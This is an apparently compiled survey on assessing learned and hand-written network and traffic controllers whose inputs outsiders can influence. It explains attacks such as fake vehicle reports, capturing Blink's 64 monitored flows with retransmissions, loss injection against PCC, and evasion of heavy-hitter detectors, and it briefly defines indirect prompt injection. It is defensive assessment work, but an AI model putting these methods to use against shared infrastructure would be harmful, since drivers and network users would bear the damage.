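# Security assessment of machine-learned controllers whose inputs an adversary can influence

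## Learned controllers and how an adversary reaches their inputs

A learned controller is a program that uses measurements of a system to choose actions on it, following a rule learned from data or trial and error rather than written by an engineer. Researchers have built learned controllers that set sending rates on the internet, time traffic lights, reroute power and allocate computing capacity. Many of the measurements come from outsiders' computers, cars and phones. Security assessment here means working out how much damage an outsider could do through those measurements alone, without breaking into the controller.

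Some of these controllers do not run real systems. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines programs that decide how many copies of an online service to run and where to put them. Operators still do not use learned versions in production at scale after more than a decade of research, so much of the evidence on attacks comes from simulators.

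### The closed loop

In a closed loop, a controller's action changes the system and therefore the next measurement. For example, a traffic light controller at a crossroads receives a count of the vehicles waiting on each approach every few seconds and picks which approach gets the green. That choice determines which cars can move, which affects the next count.

Let $s_t$ be the real state of the junction at step $t$ and $o_t = h(s_t)$ the observation, where $h$ represents the sensors. The controller's policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps the observation to an action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. The next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$, with some randomness. A traffic light that gives green to an empty road therefore has a longer queue to deal with afterwards, whereas a spam filter's error on one message does not affect the next.

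Most of the controllers in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning. The program starts with a poor policy, acts (usually in a simulator), and receives a numerical reward after each action. For the traffic light, the reward might be minus the number of cars waiting. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective as the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Nobody can tell from its parameters how it will respond to a car count that real traffic would not produce, and the simulator may never have produced such a count.

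In shared infrastructure, people supply part of the controller's input simply by using the service. Cars send the position reports from which vehicles are counted, and a sender's packets contribute to the congestion that other senders measure. The operator therefore cannot block this input without shutting down the service. A wrong action also harms people other than the one who caused it. A driver who reports ten cars that do not exist may get a green light while everyone on the cross street waits. A home thermostat differs on both points, because its owner controls the sensor and is the one who gets cold if the heating goes wrong.

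### Partial influence

That driver can alter some of the controller's inputs, within limits, and nothing more. To state this precisely, suppose the observation $o_t$ has $d$ entries. A mask $m$, a list of $d$ zeros and ones, marks with a 1 the entries that the attacker can reach. A feasible set $C$ contains the changes the attacker could actually produce. The controller then receives

$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + m \odot \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t \in C,$$

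where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that a change to an unreachable entry vanishes. The controller acts on the false observation, $a_t = \pi(\tilde{o}_t)$, but the next state still follows from the real one. Given a stated loss $\ell$, such as the number of cars waiting, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}\,\in\,C}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

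The sum runs over all $T$ steps. In practice the attacker picks a rule that produces each $\delta_t$ from what it can observe at step $t$.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides the core of this definition. Its adversary gives the controller a false state from an allowed set in place of the true one, while the environment continues from the true state. Without an allowed set, the problem can become trivial because the adversary could feed the controller anything.

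Papers differ in how they limit an attacker's changes to a controller's inputs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) lets the attacker change every coordinate, each by at most $\epsilon$. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several controllers working together and limits both the number whose observations the attacker can alter and the size of each alteration. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes the clearest case for a mask that restricts which inputs the attacker can change, since a printed patch in front of a robot's camera changes the image but not the readings of its other sensors.

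A small mask gives little protection by itself. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) compared two attackers, one who used only the reports from its own approach to a junction and one who had the full report. With a budget of ten vehicles, the first raised the average wait across the junction to 15.4 seconds and the second raised it to 16.7 seconds.

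The feasible set deserves at least as much attention. A limit of $\pm\epsilon$ on every entry is mathematically convenient, but it can allow impossible inputs. A vehicle count must be a non-negative whole number, and a packet cannot arrive before it is sent. A change that satisfies such constraints is called a realisable perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites two studies of network-security classifiers in which attacks borrowed from image recognition produced infeasible inputs.

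*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to illustrate why an adversary should be modelled as maximising harm over the whole run, not just picking the worst action at each step. An agent crosses a grid towards a target worth +1, past traps worth −1, and the adversary may misreport its position by one cell. The agent follows an exactly computed policy, with no neural network involved, and easily reaches the target when there is no interference. Under the best adversary, it repeatedly walks into a trap. The quirks of neural networks, a common explanation for this weakness, are therefore not its only cause.

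The same paper shows how to find that adversary. Once the policy is frozen, the tester can treat it as part of the environment and train an attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's actions are the allowed false observations, and its reward is the controller's loss. On two simulated walking robots, the learned attacker made the robot move the opposite way, whereas an earlier strong attack made it stop. The method needs no access to the controller's parameters, but it needs many practice runs, which for infrastructure probably means a simulator.

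Measuring an attack's effect over the whole run can also show that it does less harm than a count of changed actions would suggest. When Khilji and colleagues applied a bounded perturbation to the inputs of learned schedulers, it corrupted individual decisions but not the aggregate outcome in their simulators.

### What the attacker touches, when, and with what knowledge

Everything so far concerns observation perturbation, in which the controller receives false information while the real system stays the same. A driver could instead bring ten real cars to the junction, which would make it busier, and the count would be correct. This is an environment perturbation, and comparing sensors will not expose it because their readings are accurate. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the controller's decision at that step, whereas a change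 to the environment affects everything that follows.

Observation perturbations are among the most extensively studied attacks, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Part of the reason may be convenience, since a tester can perturb an observation in any simulator by altering a list of numbers, while altering the environment means rebuilding part of the simulator.

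Attacks also differ in when they occur. A test-time attack targets a finished controller, while a poisoning attack corrupts the data or simulator runs from which the controller learns. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger during training and presents it once the controller is in use. Studies often exclude most of these attacks by assumption. *MDRC* (2026), a proposed defence for traffic signals, considers an attacker who can corrupt the readings on their way to the controller but not its logic, parameters, rewards, training data or hardware. This is a reasonable way to isolate one interface, but good results under this assumption don't show whether the defence works against poisoned training data.

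A white-box attacker knows the controller's parameters, while a black-box attacker knows only its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues add a gray-box range between them, where an attacker might know the network's architecture but not its parameters. They justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case, not as a likely scenario. An attacker without the parameters often trains a surrogate on the controller's observed behaviour and uses it to plan the attack. In the fake-report study, the surrogate trained on one approach matched the real controller's choices only 79% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the full report. Attacks planned with the weaker surrogate still did nearly as much harm with ten vehicles, because the attacker needed to know only which direction to push the controller, not its whole policy.

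NIST also sorts attacks by what they break. The latest edition, of March 2025, has three main categories for predictive systems:

- An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly, in line with the attacker's aims.
- An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable access.
- A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model.

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for what security engineers would normally call confidentiality, because the field applies the word to both theft of a model's details and exposure of the data behind it. The edition treats generative models separately and lists indirect prompt injection (text planted in data that a language model reads, so that the model follows it as an instruction) under all three categories.

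Integrity and availability attacks are somewhat harder to separate in a closed loop. A false vehicle count that produces the wrong green is an integrity attack on the controller, but if the queue grows until it blocks the junction, the result for drivers is a loss of availability. An attack can also target the availability of the controller itself. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys inputs that make a model run slowly or use more computing resources, sometimes without changing its answer.

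### The gradient attack

A white-box attacker can use a standard method to find a damaging $\delta$. The simplest case is a linear score, the sum of each input multiplied by a weight. If the attacker may move every input by at most $\epsilon$, moving each one by exactly $\epsilon$ raises the score the most, provided the move is up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. These small changes add up, so with 1,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.5, moving each input by 0.01 shifts the score by 5.

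A neural network is not linear, but close to any particular input it behaves roughly as if it were, and the gradient plays the part of the weights: it gives, for each input, how fast the loss rises as that input increases. The attack computes the gradient, moves each reachable entry a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, clips any entry that has gone beyond the budget, and repeats:

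$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$. The repeated version is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker ascends the gradient. Where $C$ is not a simple box, the attacker moves to the nearest allowed change instead of clipping.

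Both methods come from image classification, where $L$ measures error against a correct label, but a controller has no such label. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack trained reinforcement-learning policies in this way, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They treated the policy's own top-ranked action as correct and pushed the policy away from it. This substitutes a one-step loss for the loss over the whole run, so if the attack does little damage, that is poor evidence that the controller is safe.

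The attacks targeted policies that played four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. But the paper also notes that rounding in ordinary 8-bit encoding erases the change, so an attacker who had to send the image through an 8-bit channel could not deliver it. The result shows how sensitive the policies were, but much less about who could exploit that. A variant that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels did the most damage; in Pong, the best such change was a fake ball below the real one. This variant is closer to what an outsider can do to infrastructure, where the likely attack is a few large false entries.

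In adversarial training, an attacker searches for the allowed input changes that most increase the current model's loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to do better on the changed inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as minimising, over the model's parameters, the maximum loss the attacker can cause.

Adversarial training transfers badly to controllers if done naively. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that mixing attacked observations into reinforcement learning often made training unstable or left the policy weak against strong attacks. The strength of the training attacks is hard to set because perturbations compound along a run. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the program learns nothing, and that it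 learns little from one that is too weak.

### Five questions for any assessment

A damage figure is of little use until the assessor has answered five questions. The table gives the answers for *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*.

| Question | What it fixes | The traffic-light case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can write to the input? | The mask $m$ | A participant reporting on one approach |
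| How much can they change? | The feasible set $C$ | Ten or twenty vehicles |
| What must they know? | How they compute $\delta_t$ | Behaviour on their own approach, enough for a 79% accurate surrogate |
| What does the tester measure? | The loss $\ell$ | Average wait across the junction |
| Against which baseline? | The value that the loss is compared with | 5.3 seconds without an attack; 38.9 seconds for a fixed timer |

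An operator who monitors only the reward could miss an attack. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary tries to cause safety violations without being noticed by anyone monitoring the reward.

A learned signal controller can keep drivers waiting less under attack than a fixed timer does. Ten vehicles' worth of false reports raised the learned controller's wait from 5.3 seconds to 15.4, and twenty vehicles' worth raised it to 27.2. In the same scenario, the wait was 38.9 seconds with a fixed timer, which reads no reports and so can't be attacked this way. Someone deciding whether to install the learned controller might reasonably accept the risk, though comparing it with a better-tuned conventional signal could change that decision.

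Khilji and colleagues show how much a learned controller's measured advantage depends on what it is compared with. They gave a learned autoscaler, a program that adds and removes computing capacity, measurements that were ten seconds old. It beat the simple threshold rule that came with its simulator by 965 cost units, but beat a controller equivalent to the standard one in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system of this kind, by only 23. Instead of using a single comparison, some assessments report regret, the gap between what the controller achieved in a scenario and what the best available alternative would have achieved.

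## Internet routing and video delivery: listing who can write to the inputs

The first of the five questions, who can write to the input, takes some work to answer for a system on the open internet. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt, listing who could feed false signals to networks that adjust themselves to live traffic. It is a short workshop paper and gives measurements for only one of its three main attacks, but its way of listing attackers also applies to later systems.

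The paper compares these networks to the telephone system of the 1960s, in which tones on the voice line also controlled the switches. Anyone with a device that reproduced the tones could make free long-distance calls, until the phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Internet routers have a similar separation. They choose paths using messages they exchange under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and ordinary users' packets don't affect the choice. Finding a new path this way can be slow, and traffic may be lost for hundreds of seconds after a link fails. A router that monitors users' packets can react sooner, but anyone who can send packets can influence it.

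### Three privileges and two targets

Meier and colleagues give the attacker one of three levels of privilege:

- A host attacker controls one or more machines and can manipulate whatever those machines send or receive.
- A man in the middle controls one or more links and can read, change, drop, delay or add packets there, but cannot break encryption.
- An operator attacker controls the whole network, including its configuration, perhaps after deceiving an employee.

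The paper describes the host as compromised, but the machine's owner has the same access. All three attackers are white-box attackers because they know the system's code and settings and lack only secrets such as cryptographic keys. The man in the middle can drop or delay packets without a key, so encryption only partly limits this attacker.

An attacker can target either the infrastructure, meaning the devices that forward traffic, or an endpoint, such as a video player or a file transfer program. The attacker's privilege depends on the target. An attacker who runs an entire network can reconfigure its routers, which is more than partial influence. The same attacker has only partial influence over a video service whose traffic crosses that network, because the service also receives measurements from elsewhere.

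### Blink: capturing a sample of 64 flows

*Blink* (Holterbach, Costa Molero and colleagues, 2019) proposes a system that runs inside a programmable network device and quickly reroutes traffic when a path fails. It detects failures from retransmissions in TCP, the protocol behind most web pages and file transfers. A TCP sender that gets no acknowledgement for a packet sends it again, and when a path breaks, many senders do this at once. For each block of destination addresses, Blink monitors 64 flows, where a flow is the packets of one connection. If half of them retransmit, Blink treats the path as failed and moves all traffic for that block to another path.

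Blink monitors the 64 flows in 64 cells, one per cell at a time. It assigns each flow to a cell by hashing the flow's addresses, ports and protocol. When a monitored flow ends or sends no packets for two seconds, Blink replaces it with another flow assigned to the same cell. Blink also empties all the cells every 8.5 minutes.

A host attacker can exploit this by sending flows that never go idle. These flows keep their cells while legitimate flows finish and leave theirs, so the attacker's share of the sample grows. Once the attacker holds 32 cells, it retransmits on all of them, and Blink moves traffic off a working path, possibly onto one that the attacker controls. The attacker does not need to complete a connection with the destination. This is an observation perturbation, because the original path works throughout.

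To estimate how long this takes, let $q$ be the malicious share of the traffic and $t_R$ the average time that a legitimate flow keeps its cell. Each time a cell becomes free, the next flow is malicious with probability $q$. A cell held by legitimate flows changes hands about $t/t_R$ times in $t$ seconds, and it escapes the attacker only if every new flow is legitimate. The chance that it holds a malicious flow after time $t$ is therefore

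$$p(t) = 1 - (1-q)^{t/t_R}.$$

If the cells behave independently, the number $X$ of captured cells follows a binomial distribution with mean $64\,p(t)$, and the attacker's chance of holding at least half is

$$P(X \ge 32) = \sum_{k=32}^{64} \binom{64}{k}\, p(t)^k\, (1-p(t))^{64-k}.$$

Meier and colleagues use $q = 0.0525$ and $t_R = 8.37$ seconds, the second taken from a recording of real traffic. The expected count reaches 32 when $p(t) = 1/2$, which gives

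$$t = t_R\,\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx 108 \text{ seconds}.$$

The paper, however, reports an average of 172 seconds, and about 200 seconds in simulations with Blink's own code. These figures do not follow from the printed formula, which gives about 43 captured cells at 172 seconds and 46 at 200. Under the formula, the chance of holding 32 cells already reaches 95% at about 140 seconds. A small error in $q$ explains little of the gap. The simulation had 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones, so the malicious share was 4.99%, which raises the calculated time only from 108 seconds to 113.

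The hash may explain more of the difference. If it scatters 105 malicious flows at random over 64 cells, about 12 cells get none, and the attacker can never capture those. With this correction, and assuming that each cell picks evenly among its own flows, the expected number of captured cells reaches 32 at roughly 150 seconds. Some difference remains, which someone could investigate with the public code in nsg-ethz's *Blink* repository.

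The attack succeeds on any of these estimates, because they all fall well within the 510 seconds between resets. But the gap matters to an operator who wants to reset the sample more often as a defence. A reset every 150 seconds looks safe if the attack needs 172, but by the formula the attacker would already hold about 40 cells by then. By the same formula, a malicious share of 1.1% would be enough to capture half the cells, on average, by the end of the 510 seconds. Meier and colleagues consider even 5% within reach of a small botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one person's control.

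Blink involves no machine learning. Engineers chose its threshold, and the attack needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model. The attack works because outsiders can write to the input and Blink counts every monitored flow equally, whoever sends it. An operator who replaced a learned controller with a hand-written rule would keep both weaknesses if the rule read the same packets.

Meier and colleagues point to similar weaknesses in other hand-written systems, which rely on properties of ordinary traffic that nobody enforces. SP-PIFO, which approximates priority order among packets in a switch, assumes that packets of different priority arrive in random order, so an attacker could cause delays or losses by sending them in a damaging order. FlowRadar and LossRadar monitor networks with compact data structures that engineers often size for average traffic, and an attacker could fill these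 structures until the statistics become inaccurate.

### Pytheas and PCC: spoiling what a system learns from experience

Pytheas and PCC learn while they run, by trying options and keeping what works. *Pytheas* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) makes decisions for online video, such as which server to use and what quality to stream. Clients report how well their video is playing. Pytheas groups sessions that share features such as location or address block, and learns a decision for each group. In a trial deployment, Pytheas improved video quality over an earlier prediction-based system by up to 31% on average.

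Because Pytheas groups clients so that each can benefit from the others' experience, one client's false report can affect another's video. If a botnet's machines in one group all report poor quality, Pytheas may lower the resolution for the whole group. An attacker can usually work out who belongs to a group, because the features that define it are easy to observe. A man in the middle can get the same result with an environment perturbation, by dropping packets for some members, who then truthfully report poor quality. An attacker who controls the links could also slow all traffic from one content site, so that entire groups switch to another site and overload it.

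Performance-oriented Congestion Control (PCC) sets the rate at which a computer sends data. In *PCC*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2014) wanted senders to act on the performance they observe instead of using TCP's fixed responses to events such as a lost packet. The sender tries rates slightly above and below its current one, scores each with a utility function of throughput and loss, and moves towards the better one. In an example from slides on PCC for the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, a sender compares 98 and 102 megabits per second. It moves to 98 if the higher rate causes congestion, and to 102 if packets are being lost at random.

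A man in the middle who knows the utility function can exploit PCC's trials by dropping just enough packets in each one to make the two scores nearly equal. PCC then repeats the experiment with a wider gap between the rates, up to 5% either side of the current rate. The sender keeps oscillating within that range and never settles on the right rate. Attacks on later neural congestion controllers are more elaborate.

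Meier and colleagues also argue that an attacker who did this to many senders could cause sizeable traffic swings at a shared destination. That seems to require the senders' rates to rise and fall together. If 100 equal senders each moved up or down 5% independently at random, their combined traffic would typically vary by only about 0.5%. The paper gives no measurements for either the Pytheas or the PCC attack, so how much damage they do in practice is unknown.

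### The enumeration

The table lists the channels for the three systems, with the checks that Meier and colleagues suggest. Pytheas has three rows because attackers with different privileges reach it in different ways.

| System and channel | Who writes to it | Privilege needed | Effect | Plausibility check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blink: retransmissions in 64 monitored flows | Anyone whose packets cross the device on the way to the destination | Host | Traffic leaves a healthy path | Compare the timing of retransmissions with what a real failure would produce |
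| Pytheas: quality reports | Clients in the group | Host | Worse video for the whole group | Compare throughput across the group and treat a slow minority separately |
| Pytheas: actual quality for some clients | Whoever controls a link they use | Man in the middle | Worse video for the whole group | The same comparison |
| Pytheas: actual speed of one content site | Whoever controls the links to it | Man in the middle or operator | Groups switch to another site and overload it | The same comparison, which fails if the whole group slows down |
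| PCC: packet loss during rate trials | Whoever controls a link on the path | Man in the middle | The rate swings by up to 5% and never settles | Look for losses that recur in every trial, and narrow the range of rates |

The check for Blink would compare retransmissions with the pattern that should follow a real failure. A TCP sender waits before it retransmits, and the wait depends on how long its packets usually take to make a round trip, so Blink could predict the pattern from the round-trip times of many flows. To imitate it, an attacker would have to know the round-trip times of other people's connections, which is difficult for a host or a man in the middle.

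The check takes more computation than a programmable switch can do at full speed. Meier and colleagues propose a separate supervisor that performs such checks outside the fast path, but if Blink waits for the supervisor's result, it loses some of the speed that justified watching packets. Authenticating the inputs would not protect Pytheas either, because a genuine client can sign a false report. The paper only sketches these checks and does not test them against an attacker who knows about them.

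### What STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS would list

Security engineers often start from a standard list of threats. STRIDE, which came from Microsoft, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, covers techniques for attacking systems that use machine learning. Meier and colleagues use neither, so applying either one to Blink is a matter of judgement.

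STRIDE covers the consequences well. Traffic lost on a bad path is denial of service, and traffic sent past an eavesdropper is information disclosure. It is less helpful with the cause, because an attacker who sends duplicate packets from their own machine, under their own address, hasn't impersonated anyone or tampered with anyone's data. An analyst could stretch "spoofing" to cover a faked link failure. But whether the attack works depends on what share of the flows the attacker needs and how long legitimate flows stay in the sample, and none of the six categories would prompt the analyst to ask about either.

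*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) is a useful comparison for applying ATLAS. The target system groups incoming computing jobs by what they need and assigns each group to a virtual machine. The attacker sends fake requests to find the boundaries between groups, then alters real jobs so that they are assigned to machines too small for them. The altered jobs also enter the data the system uses to form its next groups. Salmi and Bogucka map this attack to four ATLAS techniques: identifying the type of model (AML.T0014), reading its outputs (AML.T0063), evading it (AML.T0015) and eroding its integrity (AML.T0031).

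Blink has no machine-learned model, so an analyst who applied ATLAS only to machine-learning systems would leave it out of the assessment. ATLAS's evasion technique fits loosely, since the attacker crafts inputs that produce a wrong decision. If engineers replaced Blink's threshold with a learned one, the analyst could use ATLAS to add probing and corrupted training data to the list. An attacker could still capture the sample, and the analyst would still find this only by asking who can send packets through the device. Meier and colleagues' three privileges are also incomplete, because they include no separate category for a supplier whose software runs inside the operator's own system.

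### An attacker that learns to stay under the radar

Meier and colleagues worked out their attacks by hand. In *Strategic Games and Zero Shot Attacks on Heavy-Hitter Network Flow Monitoring* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026), Da Dalt and Perrig trained a neural network to find attacks. These attacks target the part of a network device that stops any one flow from taking too much bandwidth. The device cannot keep a counter for every flow, so a detector with limited memory picks out the flows that look largest, and a rate limiter restricts only those.

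In their simulation, up to 1,000 flows shared a link, the detector had 100 memory cells, and the limiter could handle 10 flows at a time. The cap was 40 units of data per second, twice the average flow's rate. They tested nine existing detection algorithms and used reinforcement learning to tune a few settings of each, such as the threshold for flagging a flow. The attacker had host privileges and could not fake its address. It chose the size, number and timing of its packets based on its last 20 actions and the acknowledgements it had received. Its score was the rate of data delivered minus the rate of data lost.

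The attacker beat the cap against all nine detectors, by between 10% and 299%. The largest excess was with a detector called Elastic Sketch, where the attacker scored 159.4 against a cap of 40. The score subtracts lost data, so the amount the attacker got through was higher than the score. With recorded internet traffic in the background, the attacker's score against Elastic Sketch rose to 671% above the cap, but its score against another detector, HeavyKeeper, was only 31.6.

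Against Elastic Sketch, the attacker learned to send at about 360 units per second while undetected and to slow to about 53 when detected. The lower rate is still over the cap, so the limiter kept dropping some of its packets. Da Dalt and Perrig think this served as a probe, because an end to the losses would show that the limiter had moved on to other flows and the attacker could speed up again. An attacker that trained and ran without acknowledgements exceeded the cap by only 69%. An assessor should therefore list what an attacker can read back from the system as well as what it can write.

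Da Dalt and Perrig found no significant correlation between a detector's performance on ordinary traffic and how well it resisted attack. They suggest that a detector tuned closely to normal traffic may be less prepared for anything unusual.

Elastic Sketch was hardened by training the detector and attacker together. Each round starts by calculating how every attack in a collection of strategies fares against every setting in a collection of detector settings. These results are used to compute a Nash equilibrium, a mix of strategies for each side such that neither could do better by changing its own mix alone. A new attack is then trained against the detector's mix, and new settings against the attacker's mix, and both are added to the collections. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this requires the detector to cope with earlier attacks as well as the latest one.

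After nine rounds, the new attack exceeded the cap by 139%, down from 299%, which Da Dalt and Perrig report as a 2.2-fold reduction. But in their own results, the original attacker, which had never trained against the hardened detector, did slightly better against it, scoring 100.7, or 152% over the cap. That makes the reduction closer to 2.0-fold. For ALBUS, a detector that started out stronger, the excess fell only from 85% to 64%.

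Keeping the detector secret may not add much protection. Da Dalt and Perrig also trained an attacker only against a flexible neural detector of their own design, then ran it against the nine real algorithms without indicating which one it faced. It exceeded the cap against all of them except, again, HeavyKeeper. Meier and colleagues had suggested hiding or varying a system's control logic as an extra layer of defence, and this result makes hiding it look less effective, at least in simulation. Da Dalt and Perrig estimate that training attackers to cope with arbitrary real networks would take orders of magnitude more computing power.

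## Congestion control: false readings and hostile networks

A computer sending a large file over the internet runs a congestion controller, which decides how much data to send and when. The sender can't observe the routers along the path directly, so it uses acknowledgements, the short packets that the receiver returns as data arrives, to work out the round-trip time, the delivery rate and which packets were lost. All three measurements depend on other people's traffic and equipment.

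### What the controller measures and sets

Most controllers set a congestion window, the amount of data the sender may have in flight (sent but not yet acknowledged). The ideal window is roughly the capacity of the narrowest link multiplied by the round-trip time with empty queues. For a 100-megabit-per-second link and a 20-millisecond round trip, that is 250 kilobytes. A smaller window leaves the link idle some of the time, and a larger one makes the excess data wait in a router's queue, which adds delay and eventually causes losses.

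Conventional controllers estimate the right window in different ways. Cubic enlarges its window until a packet is lost and then cuts it, so it tends to keep queues full. Vegas compares expected throughput with actual throughput and slows down when a queue seems to be forming. Google's BBR takes the highest delivery rate of the last ten round trips as the bandwidth $B$ and the lowest round-trip time of the last ten seconds as the empty-path delay $R$. It normally keeps at most $2BR$ of data in flight.

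Orca adds a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network adjusts the window at intervals, while ordinary TCP code goes on adjusting it with each acknowledgement. The reward in training is

$$R_t = \frac{T_t - \lambda L_t}{B_{\max}}\, D_t,$$

where $T_t$ is throughput, $L_t$ is the loss rate, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for losses and $B_{\max}$ is the maximum available bandwidth. The factor $D_t$ is 1 while the round-trip time stays within a set multiple of its minimum, and shrinks as the delay grows beyond that.

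*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018) illustrates the appeal of learned controllers using a link whose capacity alternates between 20 and 40 megabits per second every five seconds. Cubic reacts to losses, so it gets no signal when the capacity doubles and raises its sending rate only as fast as its formula dictates. A learned controller can respond to any pattern in its measurements that accompanied spare capacity during training, but it may respond the same way when someone produces that pattern deliberately.

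### A false minimum round-trip time

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested learned and conventional controllers against the same kind of adversary, a reinforcement-learning agent that runs alongside the controller. It observes the network at each step and alters either a measurement on its way to the controller or the network itself. It doesn't use the controller's parameters. The controllers ran as real code on Mahimahi, an emulator that passes real packets over links with chosen properties. The link delay was 10 milliseconds, the queue could hold twice the bandwidth-delay product, and each result is an average of three runs.

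In the false-reading test, the agent altered only the minimum round-trip time, because all four controllers use it. The controllers were Orca, BBR, Vegas and Canopy, a learned controller whose training includes formal verification. Chen and colleagues trained the agent on four simulated bandwidth traces and tested it on 14 others.

The agent's first goal was only to lower the reward $R_t$. It lengthened the queues of Orca and Canopy but cut the throughput of BBR and Vegas, whose queues got shorter. Because these effects differed, the results did not show which controller had degraded more. The revised agent minimises utilisation, the share of available bandwidth that the controller uses, and is penalised whenever the queueing delay falls below its normal level.

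| Controller | Utilisation, no attack | Reading altered by up to 5% | Reading altered by up to 50% | Loss at 50%, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 2.6 |
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 7.7 |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 10.6 |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 14.7 |

BBR's result follows from its limit on data in flight, which is proportional to $R$, so a reading at half the true value halves the limit. Random errors in the same range were enough to bring BBR down to 72.6%. Vegas stayed at 70.0% with random errors, so it seems vulnerable only to errors an adversary chooses. On three recordings from real cellular networks, the order of the two conventional designs reversed, with Vegas losing 11.5 points and BBR 7.0. Orca lost 4.3 points and Canopy 1.1.

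Chen and colleagues offer this test as a way to find out which signals a controller depends on. They say it does not model a realistic attacker, because an attacker would have to compromise the sender's measurement code to carry it out.

### Hostile bandwidth

Their other test is an environment perturbation. The agent sets the capacity of the link at each step, anywhere from 1 to 96 megabits per second. An unrestricted agent flipped between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any controller and teach the tester little. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change per step over a sliding window of $k$ steps:

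$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t} |b_i - b_{i-1}| \le 48 \text{ megabits per second},$$

where $b_i$ is the capacity at step $i$. They call this a smoothness constraint, but it is a loose one. Values drawn independently and evenly from the whole range would change by only about 32 megabits per second per step on average. The limit rules out constant flipping between the extremes and not much else.

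The test covered Orca, Canopy, Cubic, Vegas and two other conventional designs: TCP Illinois, which reacts to both loss and delay, and TCP LP, which is meant for low-priority background transfers. Chen and colleagues trained one agent against each controller and replayed the most damaging trace it produced to all six controllers. The baseline is performance on ten random traces under the same limits.

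| Controller | Random traces | Trace aimed at this controller | Worst of the six traces | Largest loss, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

On the trace aimed at Canopy, the average change in the window was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, but below 1,000 for every conventional design. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' initial suspicion that learned controllers did better because they adjust the window more smoothly. Chen and colleagues instead favor responsiveness as the explanation, because Orca's window rose and fell with the available bandwidth while Cubic's followed it only loosely. Their explanation is plausible but largely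 untested, since it rests mostly on comparing plots of the two controllers on one trace.

TCP LP fails on the trace aimed at it, in which capacity repeatedly climbs to a peak and falls again. LP doesn't slow down enough after each peak, so the queue grows a little in every cycle. Eventually the smoothed delay crosses LP's threshold and LP cuts its window sharply, possibly just as capacity is returning. It then rebuilds the window slowly and cuts it again when the queue next builds up. Orca used about 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace.

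### Are learned controllers more robust?

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are, in general, more robust than conventional ones. Their own figures support something narrower.

Cubic loses 7.7 points on the trace designed against it, and Orca loses 10.1 on its own. Orca's advantage over Cubic comes from traces designed against other controllers, and Cubic loses the most on the one designed against Vegas. The constraints on the agent trained against Cubic allowed that trace, but the one the agent found did less than half the damage. The search therefore missed much worse conditions for Cubic and may have missed them for Orca and Canopy too, so the losses in the table are lower bounds.

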